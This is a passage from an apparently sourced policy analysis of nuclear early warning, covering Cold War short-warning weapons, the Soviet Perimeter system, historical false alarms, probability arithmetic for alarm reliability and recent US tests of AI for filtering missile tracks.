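The Soviet Union's fractional orbital system, which had the shortest warning figure of all, used a modified R-36 ICBM, known to NATO as the SS-9. According to Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile*, the government formally adopted the system in November 1968, and the first regiment went on duty in August 1969, so some histories date the weapon to 1968 and others to 1969. The force never grew beyond 18 silos.

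Wright and Fetter cite a 1976 US Air Force study that estimated that, at the end of the flight, the deorbit rocket would burn for about a minute and the warhead would take another one and a half to two minutes to come down. The country under attack would have about three minutes of warning from the start of the burn.

Those three minutes are the end of a much longer flight, as with a modern weapon disguised as a satellite. When the Soviet Union first deployed the system, the United States had no infrared warning satellites in service, so it might not have noticed a launch. By the time the Air Force made its estimate, it had working satellites that could have detected the rocket leaving its silo.

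Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005) gives a different warning time for an orbital attack over the Arctic, as little as five minutes if radar alone detected it. The United States had no suitable radar covering the south in the early 1960s, so it might have detected an attack from that direction only seconds before impact. The missile typically missed by more than three miles, too far for attacking silos, and American strategists expected the Soviet Union to aim it at command centres around Washington such as the White House and the Pentagon.

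The table compares these figures with those for today's weapons. "Deployed" means a country fielded the weapon. "Feared" means planners or analysts worried about such an attack, but there is no public evidence that anyone prepared one.

| Weapon | Status | Minutes | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold War** | | | |
| Soviet bomber | Deployed | several hours | take-off |
| ICBM | Deployed | about 30 | launch |
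| Submarine missile, normal arc | Deployed | about 15 | launch |
| Pershing II, 1,800 km | Deployed | about 11 | launch |
| Submarine missile, depressed trajectory, 2,000 km | Feared | about 7 | launch |
| Submarine attack on the command system (1981 report) | Feared | 3.5 | first missile breaking the surface |
| Soviet fractional orbital weapon | Deployed | about 3 | start of deorbit |
| **Today** | | | |
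| Intercontinental glider | Deployed | about 25 | launch |
| ICBM, depressed trajectory | Feared | about 21 | launch |
| Fractional orbital weapon, northern route | Feared | about 18.5 | launch |
| Hypersonic cruise missile fired 540 km from its target | Missile deployed, attack on the US feared | about 6 | launch |
| Orbital weapon disguised as a satellite | Feared | 4 to 9 | start of deorbit |

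None of today's figures for warning time is lower than the lowest from the Cold War. The hypersonic glider, the new weapon that gets the most attention, gives more warning than an ordinary submarine-launched missile did in the 1970s.

### What governments did about it

Governments first tried to ensure that some of their forces would survive an attack. Hays records that by the late 1950s Strategic Air Command kept a significant share of its bombers on alert, and that the first American missile submarines went on patrol in 1960. Submarines at sea, unlike bombers on alert, did not need warning to survive, so they took some of the pressure off the president's decision.

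The United States also put command posts in aircraft, so that the government could still give orders after a strike on Washington or Strategic Air Command's headquarters. But when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, ordered surprise evacuations of the White House, they exposed serious shortcomings in the arrangements for getting leaders to safety. Korobushin listed the American flying command posts among the reasons Soviet officers believed that the United States was preparing to attack. The Soviet Union built its own flying command posts in the 1970s.

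Launch on warning was the most contested answer. McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general in the early 1960s that the United States would never adopt it while he was in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure enough survived. By 1968 Strategic Air Command's planners considered it the best military reply to a pindown attack, but "politically unacceptable". In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official and arms negotiator, saw three options if the silos became vulnerable: a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or moving the entire missile force to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis.

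The United States nevertheless added an option to launch under attack to its war plan in October 1979. Officials valued it mainly as a deterrent, because Soviet planners could never be sure of hitting American missiles in their silos. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that argument but rejected launch under attack as a way to keep the missile force effective. According to the study, a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". William Odom, a military aide at the White House, objected that the warning systems were not good enough and that the plan aimed American missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty. In 1981 Ronald Reagan directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do.

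Changes to missiles and crew procedures saved much of the time that made prompt launch possible. A McDonnell Douglas study allowed crews 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out a launch order, because Air Force doctrine made each crew wait until all the others were ready. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman officer in the early 1970s, told the National Security Archive that the true figure was three minutes at most, and that 11 may have been the standard in the late 1960s. If so, revised procedures saved about eight minutes, while instant analysis of satellite data might save three today. Soviet engineers also cut preparation time. Korobushin recalled that an early missile took 20 minutes to prepare and later ones took 60 seconds.

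Presidents could also delegate authority before an attack. According to Blair, top American commanders held advance instructions that allowed them to act if an attack was confirmed. The 1978 study concluded that launch under attack would require something similar, a way to transfer authority quickly to a briefed successor if the president could not be reached. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, advance delegation addresses the danger that the president is dead or out of contact, but it leaves a person to judge the evidence. It also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and an adversary cannot easily tell how far that power extends.

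The United States built a large south-facing radar at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to detect the orbital missile. It began operating in 1969, the same year as the first Soviet regiment, and covered the approach that the northern radars missed. The warhead's descent was still just as fast, but the United States no longer faced the prospect of an attack from the south that none of its radars would detect.

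Treaties removed some of the weapons. Wright and Fetter write that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 took away much of the reason for the orbital missile, which the Soviet Union had designed to get around American defences. The SALT II agreement of 1979 then explicitly banned such weapons. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries generally observed its terms, and the Soviet Union took the last orbital missile off duty in early 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine also attributes the retirement to better submarine missiles, which had given Moscow a stealthier way to strike first. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the Pershing II. Gronlund and Wright proposed a similar ban on flight tests of submarine missiles on low, or depressed, trajectories, so that neither side could trust the technique in war.

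### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system came closer than anything else in the Cold War to letting a machine decide whether to retaliate. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that the system originated in the late 1970s. Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike as the dispute over missiles in Europe grew. Perimeter would allow their forces to retaliate even if such a strike succeeded.

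Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build the system, is the source for most accounts of how it worked. Combining ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* with a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, gives these steps:

1. Senior officials switched the system on during a crisis. It was otherwise dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
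3. If they found them, the system tried to contact political and military leaders.
4. If nobody answered, authority to launch passed to someone on duty in a hidden bunker.
5. If that person gave the order, command missiles would take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Both accounts draw on the same 2009 *Wired* article, so they do not confirm each other. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says the system went on duty in 1985 with three officers in the bunker, while the Center mentions a single man in its summary.

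Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether the system needed those officers. Korobushin said that the sensors could set off the command missiles with "no need for anyone to push a button", although the system was switched on only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed an automatic trigger and senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it and it "was never realized". Surikov said General Korobushin himself had advised Akhromeev to reject it.

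Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers and abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable. Other officials said the trigger was in place for use in a crisis. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries made from notes, so they may contain misunderstandings. There is good evidence for the command missiles. Most of the testimony fits a version with officers in the bunker, but a fully automatic version remains doubtful.

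On either account, Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are far easier to recognise than the incoming missiles that Lowther and McGiffin's system would assess. Yarynich also saw it as a guard against hasty decisions based on unverified information, according to The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge*. A leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Used in this way, automation would relieve the pressure to launch on warning, but a nuclear accident during a crisis, combined with a communications failure, could look like the conditions for retaliation.

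Russia appears to have kept the system. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, as saying that it still works and that Russia has improved it.

### How far the precedent goes

Very short warning is therefore not new, and for decades both superpowers responded to it mostly without letting machines decide. They used computers to process warning data but relied on survivable forces, better sensors, faster launch procedures, delegated authority and arms control. The Soviet Union went furthest towards automation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that countries are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing the ability to strike back. This fits Surikov's testimony that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their forces and communications to survive a first strike and respond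 effectively.

None of this shows that the old arrangements were safe, since the absence of nuclear war could be due to sound design or to luck. The 1981 report did not find a procedure fast enough for a close submarine attack. The United States spent heavily on its command system in the following years, but there is no public evidence that this solved the problem. Because no attack came, it is unknown whether the aircraft would have taken off in time or whether commanders with delegated authority would have judged the evidence correctly. False alarms in 1979 and 1980 also showed that errors could easily enter the system.

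Supporters of AI can reply that today's situation is harder for reasons other than flight times. Hays points to China's rise as a near equal of the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, American crews who detected a large missile attack had one obvious suspect. A launch from a submarine or an unexpected direction could now leave crews unsure whom to blame, and a misdirected counterattack could draw in a country that had not attacked.

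Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead add to the uncertainty. They existed in the Cold War too, but Russia has since fired many such missiles in Ukraine, and nuclear-armed India and Pakistan have exchanged large conventional strikes. Crews now have to interpret more launches, from more possible attackers, in the same number of minutes. This supports using software to help people sort information more than it supports letting software decide.

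The threat to warning satellites is more serious. China is deploying weapons that could attack them, and Hays also warns that Russia may be preparing to place a nuclear weapon in low orbit. If the United States lost its infrared satellites, its warning of an ICBM attack could fall towards the 15 minutes it had in the early 1960s. Spare satellites, more radars and agreements against attacking warning systems would address that loss more directly than AI could. An attack on the satellites would itself be a warning, though an ambiguous one if they failed during a conventional war.

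Arms control has also weakened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the 1987 treaty that removed Pershing II ended in 2019. SALT II lapsed long ago, so no treaty in force bans fractional orbital weapons by name, and China never joined any of these agreements. The Cold War powers could eliminate some of their shortest-warning weapons by treaty, but doing the same today would require at least three countries to agree.

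## False alarms and the arithmetic of detection

Cold War warning systems never had a real nuclear attack to detect, but they falsely reported one several times. These false alarms are the best public evidence of how crews use a few minutes when their data conflict. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden estimates that the four best-known ones, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, probably lasted less than ten minutes each. Advocates of machine-speed assessment could see them as a case for better computers, so it matters what took up those minutes.

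### NORAD in 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Test software had fed a simulated raid into the live system. Engineers could never reproduce exactly how it happened, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter describing the timing of the false alarm. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that something was wrong, because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. A conference of senior officers dismissed the warning in less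 than six minutes.

Accounts of the military response differ. Forden writes that at least ten fighters took off, that the president's airborne command post left without him, and that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning. Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's memo is the closest source to the event, but he had reason to reassure the president.

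A faster computer would have displayed the simulated raid just as convincingly. Automatically comparing the display with the sensors could have exposed the error in seconds, but that simple consistency check needs no judgment about whether a missile is real. The Pentagon responded by moving testing to a separate centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the centre's cost at $16 million.

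At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the fault to a chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

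Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June by running its computers in the same configuration, which sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again.

Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added software to check that each outgoing message matched its source. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. This extra step slowed the first response slightly to make it more reliable.

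In a well-known story from this period, Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming. He heard of the error a minute before he planned to call the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the call in November 1979. Kimball, drawing on newly declassified documents, moved it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. If the story is accurate, the news that crews doubted the data was slow to reach the White House, and faster analysis at NORAD would not have fixed that delay.

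A lesser alarm shows how waiting can produce evidence. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brown and Brzezinski but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had detected a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the White House switchboard could have connected the president instantly, but he would have had "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have ...".

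In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. More precise tracking might have ruled out North America sooner. In October, however, an immediate judgment based on the first radar's report would have been confident but wrong.

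### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that checked alarms from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The satellites viewed the American missile fields edge-on from high above northern Europe, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The computer reported one launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the alarms occurred because the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors.

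The warning system rated the first report as having "high reliability", according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles, and neither telescopes nor radar had confirmed the launches. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and judged the alarm false.

Here the software had already done what advocates of machine-speed assessment want, but its answer was wrong, and faster processing would only have produced the same answer sooner. Radar could have settled the matter, but it could not have detected the warheads until about 15 minutes before impact. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a geostationary satellite as a backup, which viewed the missile fields from a very different angle so that glare could not blind both satellites at once.

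Popular accounts give Petrov a larger role than the evidence supports. Kimball and Forden repeat his statement that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an essay from the German digital research institute bidt, credits his decision with preventing a nuclear exchange. Korducki writes that Petrov telephoned his commanders and told them the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol add that the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have been calling him for information. That fits Korducki's account better than the claim that Petrov kept the alert to himself.

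Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. At most, he said, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which opens the channel for a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that Petrov's report may have prevented this preliminary command. In General Korobushin's account of Soviet procedure, the leadership could decide to launch before impact, but only after radar confirmed the attack. Under either account, a launch would have required more evidence than Petrov's satellites could supply, though he still deserves credit for contradicting a computer that his superiors were proud of.

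### The Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off northern Norway. It was a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues reconstructed why it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

1. The first two stages dropped away before the rocket rose above the radar horizon.
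2. The burnt-out third stage drifted into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage.
3. The fourth stage was burning at about the height and speed of a Trident's second stage.
4. The rocket shed its nose cone where a Trident would have.

The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars ahead of a larger attack. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point.

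Forden and colleagues think satellites did the most to resolve the alarm, because they showed no launches from the American missile fields. But the satellites did not cover the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which submarines could fire, which may explain why the alert lasted as long as it did. Faster computers could not have filled that gap or shown where the rocket was going before it had flown far enough to tell. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody told the radar crews, and a message to them could have prevented the alarm.

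President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) includes accounts that call the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age and others that call it routine. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards, and he rates the danger at three out of ten. Forden, by contrast, writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack.

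### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

A handful of known incidents can't show how often a warning system fails. Governments have probably kept others secret, and experts disagree about how dangerous the known ones were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis or a series of Soviet missile tests. The equipment has also changed since then. Forden observes that every fix dealt with the last fault, and that the next alarm had a different cause.

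The absence of an accidental war so far does not prove that the risk is low. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance per trial is below about 3 ÷ n. The United States has had missile warning radars for more than 60 years. Counting each year as a trial gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent a year, which would mean an accidental launch about once every 20 years on average. The true risk could also be close to zero.

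Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, try to estimate the risk by modelling the steps between a false alarm and a launch. They use fault trees, which map the failures that would have to occur together, and Poisson processes, which treat alarms as random events with a steady average rate. The model needs data, but they acknowledge in an appendix that there is little public data on how often warning conferences took place. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that nuclear risk in general is also hard to estimate because adversaries adapt.

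### How likely an alarm is to be real

An invented example can still show which numbers matter most. Suppose that:

- 1,000 events a year, such as rocket launches and patches of glare, could be mistaken for an attack
- the warning system raises a false alarm for one such event in 100,000
- it detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks
- the chance of an attack in any year is one in 10,000
- these rates stay constant and the events are independent of one another.

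Over 10,000 years, there would be ten million confusing events, and the system would raise 100 false alarms. There would also be one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, even though the system is right about 99.999 per cent of harmless events, because attacks are so much rarer than the events that resemble them.

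Now add a second sensor that also detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is:

A × D ÷ (A × D + N × f × c)

Here A is the yearly chance of attack, D is the share of attacks that both sensors detect, N is the number of confusing events a year, f is the first sensor's false-alarm rate, and c is the chance that the second sensor confirms a false alarm.

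| Arrangement | False alarms left in 10,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | about 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 0.1 | about 91% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their errors | about 10 | about 9% |

In the last row, whatever caused the first false alarm also triggers the second sensor in one case out of ten. The second sensor still rejects nearly all the other false alarms. The shared errors alone cut the chance from 91 per cent to 9 per cent.

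The assumption of 1,000 events has some historical basis. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine warning conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America, though not all the routine ones concerned something that looked like a missile. The assumed rate of one false alarm a century is generous. NORAD's warnings led to four threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, although none came close to confirming an attack.

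The chance of an attack is the least certain number in the example, and no sensor can measure it. If it rose to one in 100 a year during a long crisis, an alarm from a single sensor would have a 50 per cent chance of being real. Officers are right to take the political situation into account, but doing so makes a false alarm most believable during a crisis, when it is most dangerous. A program that calculated the probability that an alarm was real would need someone to estimate the chance of an attack beforehand, and its output would depend heavily on that estimate.

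Even 91 per cent would be below the 99 per cent threshold for retaliation in the earlier illustration of the harm a false launch might do. To reach 99 per cent, the second sensor could wrongly confirm no more than one false alarm in 10,000.

### How merging data can create shared errors

Dual phenomenology relies on satellites and radars making independent errors. The 91 per cent figure depends on those errors staying independent until a person reads the result. A single AI system that combined both data streams could undermine that independence in several ways.

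A program could use one sensor's report to adjust how it interprets the other's data. If the satellite reported five launches from Montana, the program might look for warheads along the expected paths and accept a weaker radar echo there than elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to find faint objects, but an echo that counts only because of the satellite report does not independently confirm that report.

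The program might also misread both kinds of data when a natural effect or equipment fault occurred that was missing from the simulated attacks used to train it. A software bug, a corrupted clock or an intruder in the computer could likewise affect all the data that passed through it.

A merged display can hide disagreement between its sources. In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because the command posts were receiving different numbers and the direct sensor feeds showed nothing. A program that combined those conflicting signals into a single confidence score could have removed the clues that exposed the fault.

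Designers could reduce these dangers by using separate programs for satellite and radar data, training them separately, and having each produce a result before receiving the other's. Crews could also keep the direct feeds. Separating the data would reduce sensitivity somewhat, because a low-flying cruise missile might leave traces too faint to identify from either sensor alone but noticeable in the combined data. It would therefore be reasonable to merge the data when searching for objects and keep the streams separate when confirming an attack.

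### Training on attacks that never happened

Engineers have recordings of test flights, space launches and thousands of conventional missiles to train on. They also have many years of data on glare, fires and other natural sources of infrared light. Forden and colleagues describe Russia's collection as enviable. But these records include no large nuclear attack, as Horowitz objects, and they can't include a kind of false alarm that hasn't happened yet. The reflection that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983 may have been the first of its kind since they entered service.

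Simulation can supply part of what is missing. Engineers understand rocket exhaust, orbits and radar well enough to simulate many realistic attacks with noise, failed sensors and varied weather. They could have found the 1983 problem in advance if they had included clouds that reflect sunlight. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and it cannot show how an enemy would actually attack.

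The 1979 false alarm suggests a weakness in training a detection program on simulated attacks. The data that reached the live display came from a realistic simulation of a Soviet attack. A program trained on similar simulations would probably have classified them as an attack with high confidence. Officers rejected them because the sensors had detected nothing.

Real events also come too slowly to prove that a system is as reliable as the example assumes. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 confusing events without a false alarm, or 300 years at 1,000 events a year. Checking that a second sensor wrongly confirms fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 would take about 3,000 false alarms, or 300,000 years at one a century. Engineers could run that many simulated trials quickly, but the results would apply only to the kinds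 of events they simulated.

An adversary can also study the system and try to deceive it, for example by disguising a weapon as a satellite launch. An attacker could jam one sensor, create false targets for another or break into the data links. Researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Doing the same to a warning satellite from thousands of kilometres away would be much harder, though attackers inside the network could bypass the sensor. The bidt essay also raises the possibility that an intruder could use a deepfake to impersonate a superior in the conference that assesses an alarm.

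A new weapon could cause detection errors even without deliberate deception. According to Hart and Goldwater, the American satellites of 1980 compared the infrared signature of each detection with those of earlier Soviet missiles. A missile with an unfamiliar engine or flight path might match none of them. A program that had to choose a known category could mistake it for something harmless, while one that treated everything unfamiliar as a threat would raise more false alarms. The Black Brant XII was an unusual rocket for its launch site, and the radars matched it to the wrong weapon. Designers can let a program label a detection "unknown", but people then have to investigate, which takes up the time that automated assessment was supposed to save.

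### The case for AI as a check on false alarms

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues that AI could make warnings more accurate by watching sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to faulty equipment, comparing a suspected launch with known missile signatures, and bringing in data from other sources. Agahi also warns that such a system may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. The proposal fits the NORAD alarms well, since they came from faults in computers and communications.

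A program can also learn to find faults more easily than it can learn to recognise a nuclear attack, because equipment fails often enough to provide examples. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that false data from failures in computers or communications equipment might appear two or three times a year, and engineers can deliberately cause more failures in a test centre. The crew can check the program's suggestion against another feed. The bidt essay warns that staff will have too little time to check a machine and will have to believe it. That is a serious objection to a program that announces an attack, but in 1979 officers with direct sensor data found anomalies in under a minute.

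The arithmetic supports Agahi's argument too. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth of the assumed rate, the chance that an alarm from one sensor was real would rise from 1 to about 9 per cent. For an alarm from two independent sensors, it would rise from 91 to about 99 per cent. If the two sensors still shared a tenth of their errors, it would be only about 50 per cent. These gains come from accuracy and would be just as valuable if missiles still took 30 minutes to arrive.

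A program trained to dismiss false alarms might dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts in June 1980 after officers had decided the data were wrong, and they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. An enemy who damaged or jammed a sensor before striking would create much the same pattern as an equipment failure. When the program warns of a fault, crews should therefore check the other sensors, and the program should not cancel the alarm by itself.

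## Tests and early uses of AI in missile warning

The US Space Force has tested software that dismisses false missile detections and has published a measured result, which is rare. Most of what governments and companies have released about AI in missile warning is announcements, product descriptions and requests for systems that nobody has built yet.

### Filtering false tracks

Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports for the Space Force that crews follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply only about five real events a month, far fewer than the estimate Hayes cites of six to 20 launches per quiet shift. The two sources are probably counting different things.

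In 2022 a team led by Anita McCorvey, who manages the upkeep of the DSP and SBIRS satellite systems, won $3 million in an internal competition for a plan to use machine learning to sort the tracks. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman took on the software, which compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, with records of past missiles and past false alarms. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, the method could remove 80 per cent of the false tracks without discarding a real event.

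With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, that would leave 240 false tracks. A track that passed the filter would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of being real, up from 0.08 per cent. Crews would have far fewer tracks to look at but would still need other evidence before treating one as an attack.

The strength of the result depends on how many of the tracks in the study were real, which the Space Force did not say. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, it included only about 83 real events. By the 3 ÷ n rule, finding all 83 shows only that the software probably misses fewer than 3.6 per cent of real events. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be 0.006 per cent. Even if it missed 3.6 per cent, the software would still detect an attack by hundreds of familiar missiles, but it could miss a new type of missile every time.

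Accounts differ on what human operators would see. Sodders writes that the software would reduce the number of false events shown to them. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told the defence technology site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful track and still show it to an operator, who would decide. An operator can correct a wrong label but cannot correct the software's mistake if it hides the track. Labelling every track would save less work, so the final design may hide the most clearly false tracks and label the rest.

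The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations between January and March 2025, but there is no public sign that it did. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated product page, calls the software a "concept" and advertises a cut of 70 per cent instead of 80. In November 2026, Agahi said only that the company had been developing it in 2024.

### AI in the current processing system

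A different programme, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), has reached the crews. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, accepted new FORGE data-processing software for the warning satellites. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, says the software works faster and more accurately than before, but does not mention AI. The developer, SciTec (2025), says that AI and machine learning run "throughout the stack" and help crews detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer.

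If SciTec's description is right, AI already helps turn raw satellite data into the tracks that American warning crews use. Neither organisation has published an error rate or explained whether operators can compare the AI's output with less processed data.

The missing false-alarm figure matters because SciTec's main claim is greater sensitivity. Stengel told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive, and the same can happen when software picks out fainter signals from an existing sensor. The Space Force plans to add software from other programmes to FORGE, so Northrop Grumman's filter might be added too, although neither has said so.

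### Merging satellite, radar and intelligence data

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that does more of the assessment. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to submit proposals for DIU's Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. It would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports, then link each event to a likely weapon or country. DIU wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.

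Those seconds cover only the computing, and the software would still have to wait for the rocket to climb.

DIU leaves the human role open. It wants alerts that suit analysts who review each result, supervisors who can step in, or fully automated processes, and direct links that let other machines act on the output. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project mainly as help for missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Automation is easier to justify there, since a mistaken shot usually wastes only an interceptor. If the Pentagon used the same engine to inform a president about a nuclear attack, the automated version would conflict with Cotton's 2025 promise to keep a human in the loop.

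DIU sets numerical targets for delay and data volume, but none for false alarms or missed attacks. Bidders need not show that their product is more accurate than existing systems, though such evidence would count in their favour. DIU does require a confidence score with each alert. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Engineers can check calibration for test launches and battlefield missiles, but not for nuclear attacks.

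DIU also requires the software to record which data each result came from. Crews could then see whether satellite and radar evidence each supported an alert, so a merged display would be less likely to hide a disagreement between the two.

Companies are making similar plans for missile defence. Peck notes that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026, and that BAE and Scale AI are also working together. These agreements to develop products are evidence of demand, but they do not show how well the products would work.

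### Predicting a glider's path

Because it is uncertain where a glider will land, researchers have also tried to predict its path. Baradaran (2025), in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures*, trained a neural network on a simulated flight. The simulation covered five minutes in steps of a tenth of a second, starting with the missile at a height of 80 km and a speed of 5.1 km per second. The network predicted the missile's next position from a series of recent ones. Baradaran used 80 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing.

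The average error was 1.83 per cent, a result Baradaran calls highly accurate. In distance, the error was about 3,100, presumably in metres, the unit the simulation uses for positions. At its starting speed, the missile moves 510 metres in a tenth of a second. If the network was predicting one such step ahead, as the description of the method suggests, assuming that the missile had not moved would have produced a smaller error.

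The simulated missile also could not make the sideways turns that keep a glider's target uncertain, though it could climb and dive. Baradaran set the missile's heading to zero, and nothing in the published equations changes it.

Other researchers have worked on more varied flights. Baradaran describes a model by Liu and colleagues that predicted the paths of three types of glider using different manoeuvres. Bartusiak and colleagues trained programs to tell gliders from ballistic re-entry vehicles from segments of their flight paths. They found that accuracy improved as more of the flight became available, which is a drawback for warning because a president needs the answer early. Baradaran's experiment involved no operators, so it does not show how a crew would use such a prediction.

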